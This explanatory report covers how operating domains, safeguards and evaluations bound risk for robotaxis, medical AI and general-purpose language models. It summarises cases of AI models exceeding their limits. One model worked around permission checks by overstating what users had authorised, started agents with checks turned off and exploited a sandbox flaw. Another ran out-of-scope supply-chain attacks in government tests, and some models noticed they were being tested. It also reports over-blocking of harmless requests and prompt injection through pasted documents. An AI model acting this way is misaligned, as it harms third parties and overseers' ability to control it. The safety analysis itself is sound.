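In countries that use the UN system, UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to control how they update software and to check before each update whether it affects anything an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The developer of a learned component often can't tell by inspection what an update affects, so this check requires another round of testing.

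### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical-device regulation has a method designed for repeated retraining, called a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each.

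The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for a reviewer to assess them.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each modification, including the data and the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, both individually and together.

Suppose the company behind the app that helps dermatologists decide which moles to biopsy has FDA authorisation for one phone camera and wants to add others. Its plan could allow retraining for cameras above a stated resolution. The protocol might require 2,000 new images from each camera, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and a retrained model that catches at least 95 percent of melanomas without doing worse on the original camera. Under the plan, the company may not release a version that catches only 93 percent. Offering the app to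 patients at home would need a new submission, however well the model performs, because it changes the intended purpose.

The plan's main advantage is that the company and the regulator agree on what counts as enough evidence before either knows the result. Without that agreement, a company that has spent months on a model that reaches 93 percent might find reasons to treat 93 percent as enough.

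Repeated testing can still undermine the criterion. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the versions are tested on the same images, the results aren't independent and the chance would be lower, but the developers may gradually fit the model to those images. A careful protocol would limit the number of attempts or require fresh images.

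The plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw. It suits a camera upgrade much better than a change of architecture or a new disease. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance, and that were part of the original assessment, don't count as substantial modifications requiring a new assessment.

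The FDA makes the manufacturer think through future changes at the start so that later ones need less review, whereas NHTSA reviews each extension for Zoox when it comes. NHTSA's approach has some merit for a robotaxi, since nobody can specify in 2026 every street and weather condition that Zoox will want to add by 2028. Retraining a detector for use in the same conditions is more predictable and would fit an FDA-style plan.

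### The dispute over gradual widening

Supporters of gradual widening argue that some evidence comes only from real operation, and that a small service limits the harm while the company collects that evidence. The smoke incident fits this argument, because Zoox's fleet was small, nobody was hurt, and the company found and addressed a weakness that its testing had missed.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, supported the exemption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, partly because it would speed the widespread deployment of safe automated vehicles and help maintain American leadership. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to avoidable deaths, but the evidence has to establish that they are safer. National leadership is irrelevant to how fast a fleet can safely grow.

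A calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose 100 taxis drive 50,000 miles each in a year, 5 million in total, without a serious crash. If crashes are independent and the rate is constant, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 5 million miles, or 0.6 per million. (The 3 comes from solving e⁻ˣ = 0.05.) If the fleet then grows to 2,500 taxis driving 125 million miles a year, the small fleet's record can't rule out up to about 75 serious crashes a year.

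The same calculation is a reason to let the fleet grow. To show with the same confidence that its fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for all US traffic, the company needs about 300 million miles without a death. Driving that far would take a fleet of 100 vehicles 60 years and a fleet of 2,500 less than two and a half. An authority that required this proof before allowing growth would in effect stop a small fleet from growing.

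Less serious events provide evidence sooner. Zoox must supply monthly counts of lane departures, disengagements and citations, which can show that its vehicles are performing worse long before anybody dies. These counts are useful only to the extent that they predict serious crashes, and a company that works to reduce lane departures may not reduce the failures that kill people.

Miles already driven are also less useful as evidence of safety when conditions change. A million miles in Las Vegas is little evidence of how a vehicle will handle fog in San Francisco, and miles driven with old software are weaker evidence for new software. A larger fleet can create new hazards even on the same streets in the same weather, as the mass stalling in San Francisco showed. It would be prudent to change one thing at a time (the number of vehicles, the area, the permitted weather, or the software) and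 then wait long enough to see the effect, though companies have commercial reasons to change several at once.

Manufacturers have more reason to request wider operating terms than narrower ones. Under NHTSA's scheme, the manufacturer asks for wider terms and presents its evidence. For the terms to be narrowed, the agency usually has to notice a problem, often in reports the manufacturer wrote.

California's experience with Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows how much regulators rely on what companies report. On 10 August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles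 suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, which Cruise denied. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a $1.5 million penalty for omitting the dragging from its crash reports.

The DMV acted within about three weeks, so an authority can narrow permission quickly once it knows what happened. But the car's fallback was found to be dangerous because it hurt the pedestrian, who hadn't agreed to take part in a trial or even chosen to get in the car, as a passenger does.

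The timing of the Zoox grant raises a milder version of the same worry. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, is dated 16 July, the day after Zoox released its update. NHTSA granted the exemption two weeks later, too soon for there to be much evidence from the road about whether the update works in heavy smoke. The recall didn't contradict NHTSA's finding of equal safety, because that finding concerned the equipment. The first Operational Authorization was the right place to address smoke, for example by keeping vehicles away from reported fires until Zoox had shown how they respond.

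NHTSA could more easily defend widening an authorisation if it set the criteria in advance, as the FDA does. An authorisation might allow Zoox to add a second district after a stated number of miles with no more than a stated rate of inappropriate stops, and require it to give up a district if the rate doubles. In its guidance, NHTSA asks applicants which thresholds they use to decide that a system is acceptably safe, but the guidance sets none for moving from one authorisation to the next.

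## Whether general-purpose models can have a bounded domain

An ODD sets conditions for a task that is already settled. The taxi company can list streets and a rain limit because its cars have one job. The same general-purpose language model may draft a doctor's letter, search a bank's software for flaws and help a child with fractions, and no list of conditions would suit all of these.

Khlaaf argued in 2023, when GPT-3 and Bard were typical of such models, that a general model can have a domain only after somebody has chosen a use for it. The argument has four steps:

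1. A system's risk depends on its use and its surroundings.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed use.
3. It has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risk as a whole.
4. Each intended use therefore needs its own risk assessment, within its own ODD.

Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Trying to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before anyone uses it would go against established safety practice.

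The comparison also gives a reason to doubt step 3. Authorities certify aircraft engines separately from aircraft. Certifying an engine doesn't show that any aircraft is safe, but it settles some questions once for every aircraft that uses the engine. Authorities may likewise be able to settle some questions about a language model once for every system that uses it.

### A clinic's letter-writing assistant

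An assessor goes through the five categories of Khlaaf's taxonomy for each use. Suppose a clinic wants a language model to draft letters to patients and specialists from the doctors' notes. A doctor reads and signs each draft.

| Category | In the clinic | A hazard it brings to light |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health care, letters only | A letter tells the patient to take 50 mg when the notes say 5 mg |
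| Users and agents | The doctor who signs, the patient who reads | The doctor signs 40 drafts in a row without reading them |
| Vector (the part of the system where the hazard arises) | Notes, model, email software | The model obeys a sentence in a pasted document as if it were an instruction |
| Protected characteristics | Language, age, disability and others | A simplified letter for someone with little English leaves out a warning |
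| Assets | Patient records, staff time, money | A letter includes another patient's test results |

The assessor considers every category, including those that look harmless, and asks how they interact. For example, a patient with little English is less likely to notice a wrong dose. Khlaaf also wants the assessor to specify the role of the human in the loop, and lists nine possibilities. If the doctor is there to catch mistakes, the clinic has to allow time for reading, because a signature that only makes somebody accountable does nothing to prevent the wrong dose.

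Each hazard then gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Suppose one letter out of 500 in a pilot study contains a wrong dose. That frequency is "occasional" (C) on Khlaaf's scale, and a wrong dose can kill, so the hazard is a 1C. The clinic might have ordinary software copy doses from the record so that the model never writes them. It would then rate the hazard again, and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

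Khlaaf calls estimating these frequencies an open problem and leaves it to other work, but the clinic would soon face it. By the same calculation as for the taxis' crash record, a pilot of 500 letters without a wrong dose is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent, which is still "occasional". The clinic would need about 3,000 correct letters to move the hazard down one frequency category.

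The taxonomy works better as a checklist of hazards than as a format for an ODD, because it lists sources of harm and the people it can reach but sets no limits. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) has a list closer to operating conditions, including the tasks, the data sources, the location and the ways users interact with the system. Using both lists, the clinic could write that the assistant drafts referral and appointment letters, in English, from notes in the clinic's own records, for a doctor who signs each one. Ordinary software can enforce most of these conditions, for example by offering a form instead of a chat window.

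A taxi company may exclude snow from its system's domain, but a clinic can hardly exclude elderly patients. Protected characteristics such as age therefore determine what the clinic should test inside the domain, and have little to do with where the boundary lies.

Notes unlike any the assistant has handled before are also hard to detect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want a system to warn the user or decline when an input is rare in its training data. A clinic that rents a model doesn't know what the training data contained, so it would have to compare new notes with those from its own pilot.

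The assistant can therefore have a bounded domain even though the model inside it does not. The model keeps its abilities outside that domain, and an instruction hidden in a pasted document might still cause it to use them.

### Objections to the argument

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether a company sells it as a tutor or as a letter-writer. Developers can test for this ability without knowing who their customers will be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports such tests. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

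This only partly refutes step 3. The threshold specifies a user, a purpose and an amount of help, so it still concerns a particular use. Anthropic chose that use because it is among the worst. Developers can assess a few extreme uses and leave the rest, much as an authority certifies an engine. But a model that passes all these tests may still make a serious error in a use nobody assessed, such as writing a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

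Even one extreme use is hard to assess. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether the model passes the threshold, and treats it as if it does.

Another objection is that people who want to do harm will ignore a declared domain. A taxi's own software enforces its ODD, but a sentence in a manual limiting a model to drafting letters does nothing to stop a criminal. Khlaaf partly answers this by treating a security threat as one kind of hazard, so the assessor can enter misuse in the table with everything else. This records the misuse, but something other than the declaration has to prevent it. The clinic can prevent misuse by its own staff with a form and a login,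 while the company that sells access to the bare model has to find another way.

Developers also can't see every application. A model's developer may not know that a particular clinic exists, or how its doctors check letters. Khlaaf anticipates this and writes partly for organisations that use AI they didn't build. The clinic can judge better than the developer how a wrong letter would harm its patients, but it is less able to judge how often the model will produce one. The developer may also replace the model with a new version before the clinic has finished its 3,000 letters.

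Dividing the work by application also leaves a gap. If thousands of clinics use the same model and it makes the same mistake about a recently renamed drug, each clinic may find a small risk even though the total is large. The developer or a regulator that collects reports from many clinics could notice this, but no single clinic could. The mass stalling of Waymo's taxis was a similar problem, because a rule that worked for one car failed when hundreds followed it at once.

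Khlaaf's argument therefore holds for everyday harms, where the setting determines most of the risk. But it does not justify leaving the model itself unassessed, because a few abilities are dangerous in so many settings that somebody has to restrict them before the applications exist.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers can't set in advance what a general-purpose model will be used for, so they restrict who has access to it, which requests it answers, which tools an agent can reach, and whether it is available to the public or only inside the company.

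Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Biologists apply through one verification programme and security specialists through another. The cybersecurity programme didn't include Mythos 5.1 at release, but *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later Anthropic announcement page, lists it among the models for which security teams can apply.

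The cyber safeguard on Fable 5.1 works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags those that seem to concern hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 in June, customers could also choose a plain refusal, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and users saw a message when the weaker model took over.

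This fallback resembles the switch to a simpler controller in the Simplex architecture. But engineers choose a Simplex backup because they have good reason to trust its behaviour, whereas Opus 4.8 is an acceptable backup because it is less able to do damage.

What the same weights can do for a user depends heavily on whether the user's account gives access to Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 5, a general-use model, succeeded in 131. Anthropic reports no score for Fable 5.1. It reasons that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because the safeguards triggered in all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

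Anthropic's limits on Fable 5.1 allow some ordinary security work and block other parts of it. The model will look for flaws in source code but won't write an attack that exploits them, test a network by trying to break in, or search for flaws in compiled programs, according to the technology site tbreak's summary of Anthropic's announcement. Allowing the search for flaws carries some risk because attackers need to find them too, and the block can hinder defenders, who sometimes need a working attack to show that a flaw matters. Anthropic accepts that it will block some harmless requests. It claims about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per coding session than with Fable 5, and 85 percent fewer false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions.

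Anthropic excludes hacking from Fable 5.1 because the model is too good at it, so the boundary is closer to a use policy enforced by software than to an operational design domain. A clinic cannot tell from this boundary whether the model writes reliable letters.

Checking identity outside the model is important because the model judges it poorly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Typing "I am a licensed security tester" should therefore not give a user looser safeguards. The access tiers instead rely on vetted organisations to protect their accounts, since anyone who steals a login also gets the looser safeguards.

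OpenAI restricts its cyber-capable models in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full functions.

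### Permissions for agents

The most useful boundary for an agent is often a limit on what it can access. The office travel agent with access to one mailbox and a capped company card can't empty the firm's bank account, whatever messages it receives. These limits are like a geofence, because other software enforces them and nobody has to predict every situation the agent will meet.

An agent that is trying to finish a task may look for gaps in the limits set on it, unlike a driverless taxi operating within a geofence. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started further agents with the permission checks turned off. These events made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and all were attempts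 to complete the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

A rate below 0.01 percent could still mean almost 100 events in a million outputs, and a company with many agents may produce a million outputs quickly. How much this matters depends on how the company enforces the permission. An overstated authorisation won't get an agent into the payroll system if the agent never receives the password. If the password is available and the agent has only been told not to use it, the boundary depends on the model following that instruction.

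Access tiers don't stop a model from exceeding its authorised scope. Vetting users protects outsiders from malicious customers, but it wouldn't have protected an honest customer from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it didn't reliably stay within its scope. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra with its most dangerous functions closed to most people because the dangerous requests were recognisable. GPT-6.1 Astra might exceed its permissions during any long task, even a harmless one, so there was no comparable set of requests to block. OpenAI could only give it much narrower permissions, retrain it or withhold it.

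### How capability thresholds trigger restrictions

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for particular protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four:

| What the AI system can do | What Anthropic plans in response |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Filters on requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding ways around the filters, security against theft of the weights |
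| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong for a wider range of requests, and policy proposals for governments |
| Sabotage important work, in a setting where people rely on it heavily and give it sensitive access | Published reports on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Logs of all critical AI development, checks of the model's behaviour, research on security, outside review |

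Anthropic considers its last threshold for AI research crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

The last two thresholds account for risks from using a model inside the company before release. Anthropic expects sabotage to be a concern first at AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. It recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that even a chief executive can't bypass on the internal use of highly capable models. The 2026 escapes from test environments support this concern, since they happened before or outside any public release.

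In practice, the thresholds don't strictly determine the restrictions. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare weapons experts, but restricted advanced biology requests anyway. Under its separate framework for cyber risk, it placed the model in the lower of two tiers, but still added the safeguards described above because the model's test results were strong. This caution is sensible when the tests are imprecise, but it also shows that restrictions depend on the company's judgement, and the company could one day be too lenient.

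GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy was firmer, with Anthropic promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

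That may be true, but a taxi company couldn't use the same argument to drive in heavy rain because its competitors do. It would need the regulator's permission, and so would they. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, since it thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. (Governments have occasionally restricted access to a model directly. Anthropic mentions export controls on Mythos 5, which have since been lifted.)

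OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where its Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development. The same day, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, yet both companies reserved the full cyber functions for vetted users. A level means little outside the framework that defines it, so a customer can't conclude from the labels that one model is safer than the other.

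Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one. For levels that concern AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal use. The threshold therefore determines when a safety case is required, and the restrictions depend on what is needed to support that case.

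### Four decisions around a small model

Thresholds help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, but somebody still has to arrange the safeguards so that they work together on each request. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, do this for small language models that an organisation runs on its own computers. Their design, SafeShield, uses existing kinds of filter and divides the work into four decisions:

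| Decision | Question | How SafeShield answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter? | It compares the request with patterns for harmless and harmful requests, and a small model looks for attempts at manipulation |
| Routing | Which rules apply to it? | It finds similar stored examples, and a language model uses them to identify the purpose |
| Evidence | Is there enough material to support an answer? | It searches a set of documents and compares the quality of the match with a threshold |
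| Release | May this answer go out? | It screens the text for harm, checks whether repeated answers agree, and compares the answer with the documents it found |

A rejected request stops at admission. The documents found for the evidence decision go on to the release check, which can then compare the answer with them. SafeShield also records each decision with its rule, evidence and outcome, including decisions to let something through. If the clinic's assistant sent a wrong letter, an investigator could see at which decision the failure first appeared.

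The protected model gave a harmful answer to one of 400 harmful requests from a standard test (0.25 percent), compared with 15.75 percent for the same model without protection. Removing only the input check raised the rate to 6.75 percent. Removing only the output check made no difference, probably because these attacks were all visible in the request.

SafeShield compares less favourably when harmless requests are included. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked 88 percent of the harmful ones and 10.5 percent of the harmless ones. The unprotected model refused 69 percent of the harmful prompts and 1.5 percent of the harmless ones. If one request in a hundred were harmful, only about 8 percent of SafeShield's blocks would be correct, against about 32 percent of the unprotected model's refusals. For a clinic whose staff rarely ask for anything dangerous, the additional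 harmless requests blocked could outweigh the benefit of blocking more harmful ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the connections between the decisions matter by cutting them while leaving every filter in place. When the system recorded a rejection at admission but continued, the share of harmful requests it stopped unsurprisingly fell from 81.5 to 54 percent. When the release check no longer received the documents, its accuracy fell from 96 to 69.5 percent, and it blocked 34 percent of answers instead of 5.5 percent. The answers it released were about as faithful to the documents as before, so losing this connection mainly caused false exclusion, with the check rejecting good answers it could no longer confirm.

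SafeShield correctly handled 83 percent of a mixed set of 600 test cases that Zhou and colleagues assembled themselves. It did worst, at 70 percent, on answers that required a judgement about what is acceptable, such as comparisons between protected groups.

The design could enforce a bounded domain, but these tests don't show that it would. Routing is the natural step at which to detect that a request isn't for a referral letter. Zhou and colleagues tested routing on 2,002 banking queries, and it identified the purpose of about 83 percent correctly. But every query had one of 77 known purposes, so the test couldn't measure how well the system recognises a request that fits none of them.

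A clinic would also want to change two of the rules. SafeShield admits any request that matches a harmless pattern, even if another filter would have rejected it, so attackers could try to imitate those patterns. If SafeShield finds no suitable documents, the model answers without them, but an assistant that can't find the patient's notes should write nothing. The design treats each request separately, so it would need further checks to supervise an agent that acts over many steps.

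### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer's filters, access limits and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies, and Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Refusals can also weaken by accident, since shrinking a model to fit on a small device sometimes makes it less safe.

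If Anthropic published the weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, the distinction between the two would disappear. A user could run the model without the filters and then remove its refusals. The result would be close to what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards that the company uses to test for dangerous abilities. Those tests show how much a closed model's safeguards have to block. Once the weights are published, the same tests show roughly which abilities are available to every user.

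Theft of a model's weights has the same effect. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore cover both stolen weights and misuse by customers. They include security against well-resourced attackers once a model could help develop new biological weapons.

Published weights can make an honest application easier to bound. The clinic could run the model on its own computers, so that patients' notes never leave the building. It could also keep using the same version, so its evidence from 3,000 letters would stay valid until it chose to change the model. But it would have to supply and maintain all the safeguards itself.

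None of this restrains someone who downloads the same model to do harm. The developer can't recall the copies, so nobody can narrow the permission afterwards the way NHTSA can when it orders Zoox's vehicles off the road. A decision to publish therefore has to rest on what the most dangerous plausible user could do with the model after removing its refusals and training it further.

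## How the layers are assessed, singly and together

A developer's tests of its complete product, with filters and monitoring, do not show how a downloaded copy of the model will behave after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests. Single layers can also fail in systems that remain under their operator's control, for example when a taxi's rain sensor breaks. An assessor therefore needs evidence about each layer alone and about all of them together.

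### A claim for each layer

Good evidence for one layer may be worthless for another, because each supports a different claim. For the taxi company, the claims might be these:

| Layer | What the company has to show | Evidence | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The detector meets its requirements in every permitted condition | Test images for each condition, with a separate score for each | Far more misses on rainy nights than elsewhere |
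| Stated conditions | The rules exclude the conditions the taxi can't handle | Comparison with what actually happens in the city | A crash for which the car was unprepared, although every rule permitted the drive |
| Monitor | It notices nearly all departures in time | Staged departures, and readings from independent instruments | A cloudburst that a weather station recorded and the car didn't |
| Fallback | The car reaches a safe place from wherever it starts | Trial stops, including in forbidden weather and with many cars at once | A car that parks across a fire station's exit |
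| Authorisation with oversight | The authority learns of problems and can act on them | Audits of incident reports, and drills in which it orders the fleet off the road | A crash report that leaves out the worst part |

The last column is worth filling in before the tests begin, because a company that has written down which finding would refute a claim will have more trouble explaining that finding away.

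A language model needs similar evidence, though its layers are different. Its developer might have to show that the model stays within its assigned task, that the filters catch the model's errors, and that a blocked request ends in a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

On 28 September 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a test of one layer. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI placed the model in simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises. In the simulations, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Other language models made up the responses to Astra's commands, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters supposed to block attacks in the released product.

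According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build on, and the software in this case was outside the scope of the exercise.

These figures measure the model in a tempting situation, not the deployed system. Estimating how often OpenAI's customers would see such an attack also requires knowing how often real work resembles the simulation and how often the classifiers miss an attempt. To use invented numbers, if one task in 10,000 resembled the simulation and the classifiers missed one attempt in 50, there would be about six attacks in ten million tasks. The real values of those two inputs can't be obtained from AISI's test.

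Testing with the classifiers off still makes sense. OpenAI protects its models against cyber abuse with refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abusers. If AISI had left everything on and seen no attacks, it couldn't have told whether the model behaved well or the filter blocked its bad behavior. The difference matters if the filter fails or a vetted customer gets a looser one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes the same approach to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI ran those tests without its production safeguards and notes that they measure only one layer.

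The wording of the task made a large difference. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, according to the system card. When they excluded it more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A clear statement of scope is thus a cheap deployment-side measure, at least for this model. (The 60 samples are 12 percent, well below the 29.2 percent that AISI reported three weeks later, and the reason for the gap is unclear.)

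OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be right, because whether a model stays in scope depends on the situation, just as a pedestrian detector's miss rate depends on the weather. Neither percentage means much without a description of the test. OpenAI built its evaluation around a failure it already knew about, and a developer can fix a known failure without fixing similar ones. AISI, whose test also grew out of earlier incidents, says that how to find failures no previous model has shown is an urgent open question.

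### Models that suspect a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the 29.2 percent is much weaker evidence about real networks. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then took actions outside their permitted scope.

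Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

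OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Each model produced the next step, and a monitor rated the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Leaving out the tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated made little difference to the comparison. The counts include only what the monitor noticed, and they come from work inside OpenAI, where few people are trying to misuse the model. They are fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding.

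Other tests remove only some of the layers. In a December test, models attacked a simulated company network that had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

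Removing layers for a test can be dangerous, so testers need to replace any protection they take away. In an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It isolated the agents from its own infrastructure. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations without permission, and it named the internet access and the disabled classifiers as central to what happened.

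### What a clean record shows

For taxis, the usual evidence about the whole system is a record of miles driven. The earlier estimate for a small fleet applies to any mileage. If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, the company can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious crashes is below about 3/n per mile.

After a million crash-free miles, the bound is 3 crashes per million miles. If only 1 percent of those miles, or 10,000, were in rain, the bound for rain is 3 per 10,000, or 300 per million, which is a hundred times weaker. A car that crashed 200 times per million miles in rain, and never in dry weather, would still have about one chance in seven of completing the million miles without a crash. To bring the bound for rain down to 3 per million with the same mix of weather, the fleet would have to drive 100 million miles.

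The formula gives no bound for conditions in which the fleet has never driven. It also assumes that the miles are independent, but 10,000 rainy miles from one weekend carry less information than 10,000 spread over a year.

When events have occurred, the numerator grows:

| Events in n miles or trials | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

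The same table applies to tests. Under the stricter instructions, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 samples, an observed rate of 0.4 percent, but the true rate in that simulation could be as high as about 1.3 percent.

### Measuring coverage with a probabilistic ODD

Even a large, correctly run test can mislead if its mix of cases differs from the mix the program will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7 percent.

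Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured catalogue of what the domain contains. In the main example, automatic trains, it includes tracks, signals and weather. The catalogue divides the domain into too many combinations of conditions for anyone to estimate each probability by hand. Engineers enter only how common each condition is by itself, and describe the connections between conditions as functions (for instance, it is warmer in summer than in winter). An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination.

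The connections matter because the separate frequencies don't determine the combined ones. Suppose that 10 percent of the taxis' driving is in rain and 40 percent is at night:

| Condition | Share if rain is equally common by day and night | Share if most rain falls at night | Detector's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 54% | 58% | 1% |
| Dry night | 36% | 32% | 2% |
| Rainy day | 6% | 2% | 2% |
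| Rainy night | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| **All driving** | 100% | 100% | 1.78% or 2.06% |

If the company had no test images of rainy nights, its tests would still cover 96 percent of the driving in one city and 92 percent in the other. But rainy nights account for 22 and 39 percent of the misses in those cities, respectively. A coverage figure therefore needs to come with a list of the missing conditions and how dangerous they might be.

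Wiesbrock also derives rules for when to stop testing. In the simplest case, where no misses are allowed, the same 3/n rule means that the company needs about 300 representative images to show that the overall miss rate is below 1 percent. Only about 12 of these would show rainy nights, too few to estimate the miss rate in that condition well. The company can instead test each condition on as many images as it needs, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in the city. Wiesbrock's two testers could have arrived at 90.7 percent this way.

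The probabilities need evidence too. The company can take the frequency of rain from weather records, but it would have to guess how often a vehicle will meet a pedestrian in a bulky costume. It also has to change the probabilities when the service moves to another city.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

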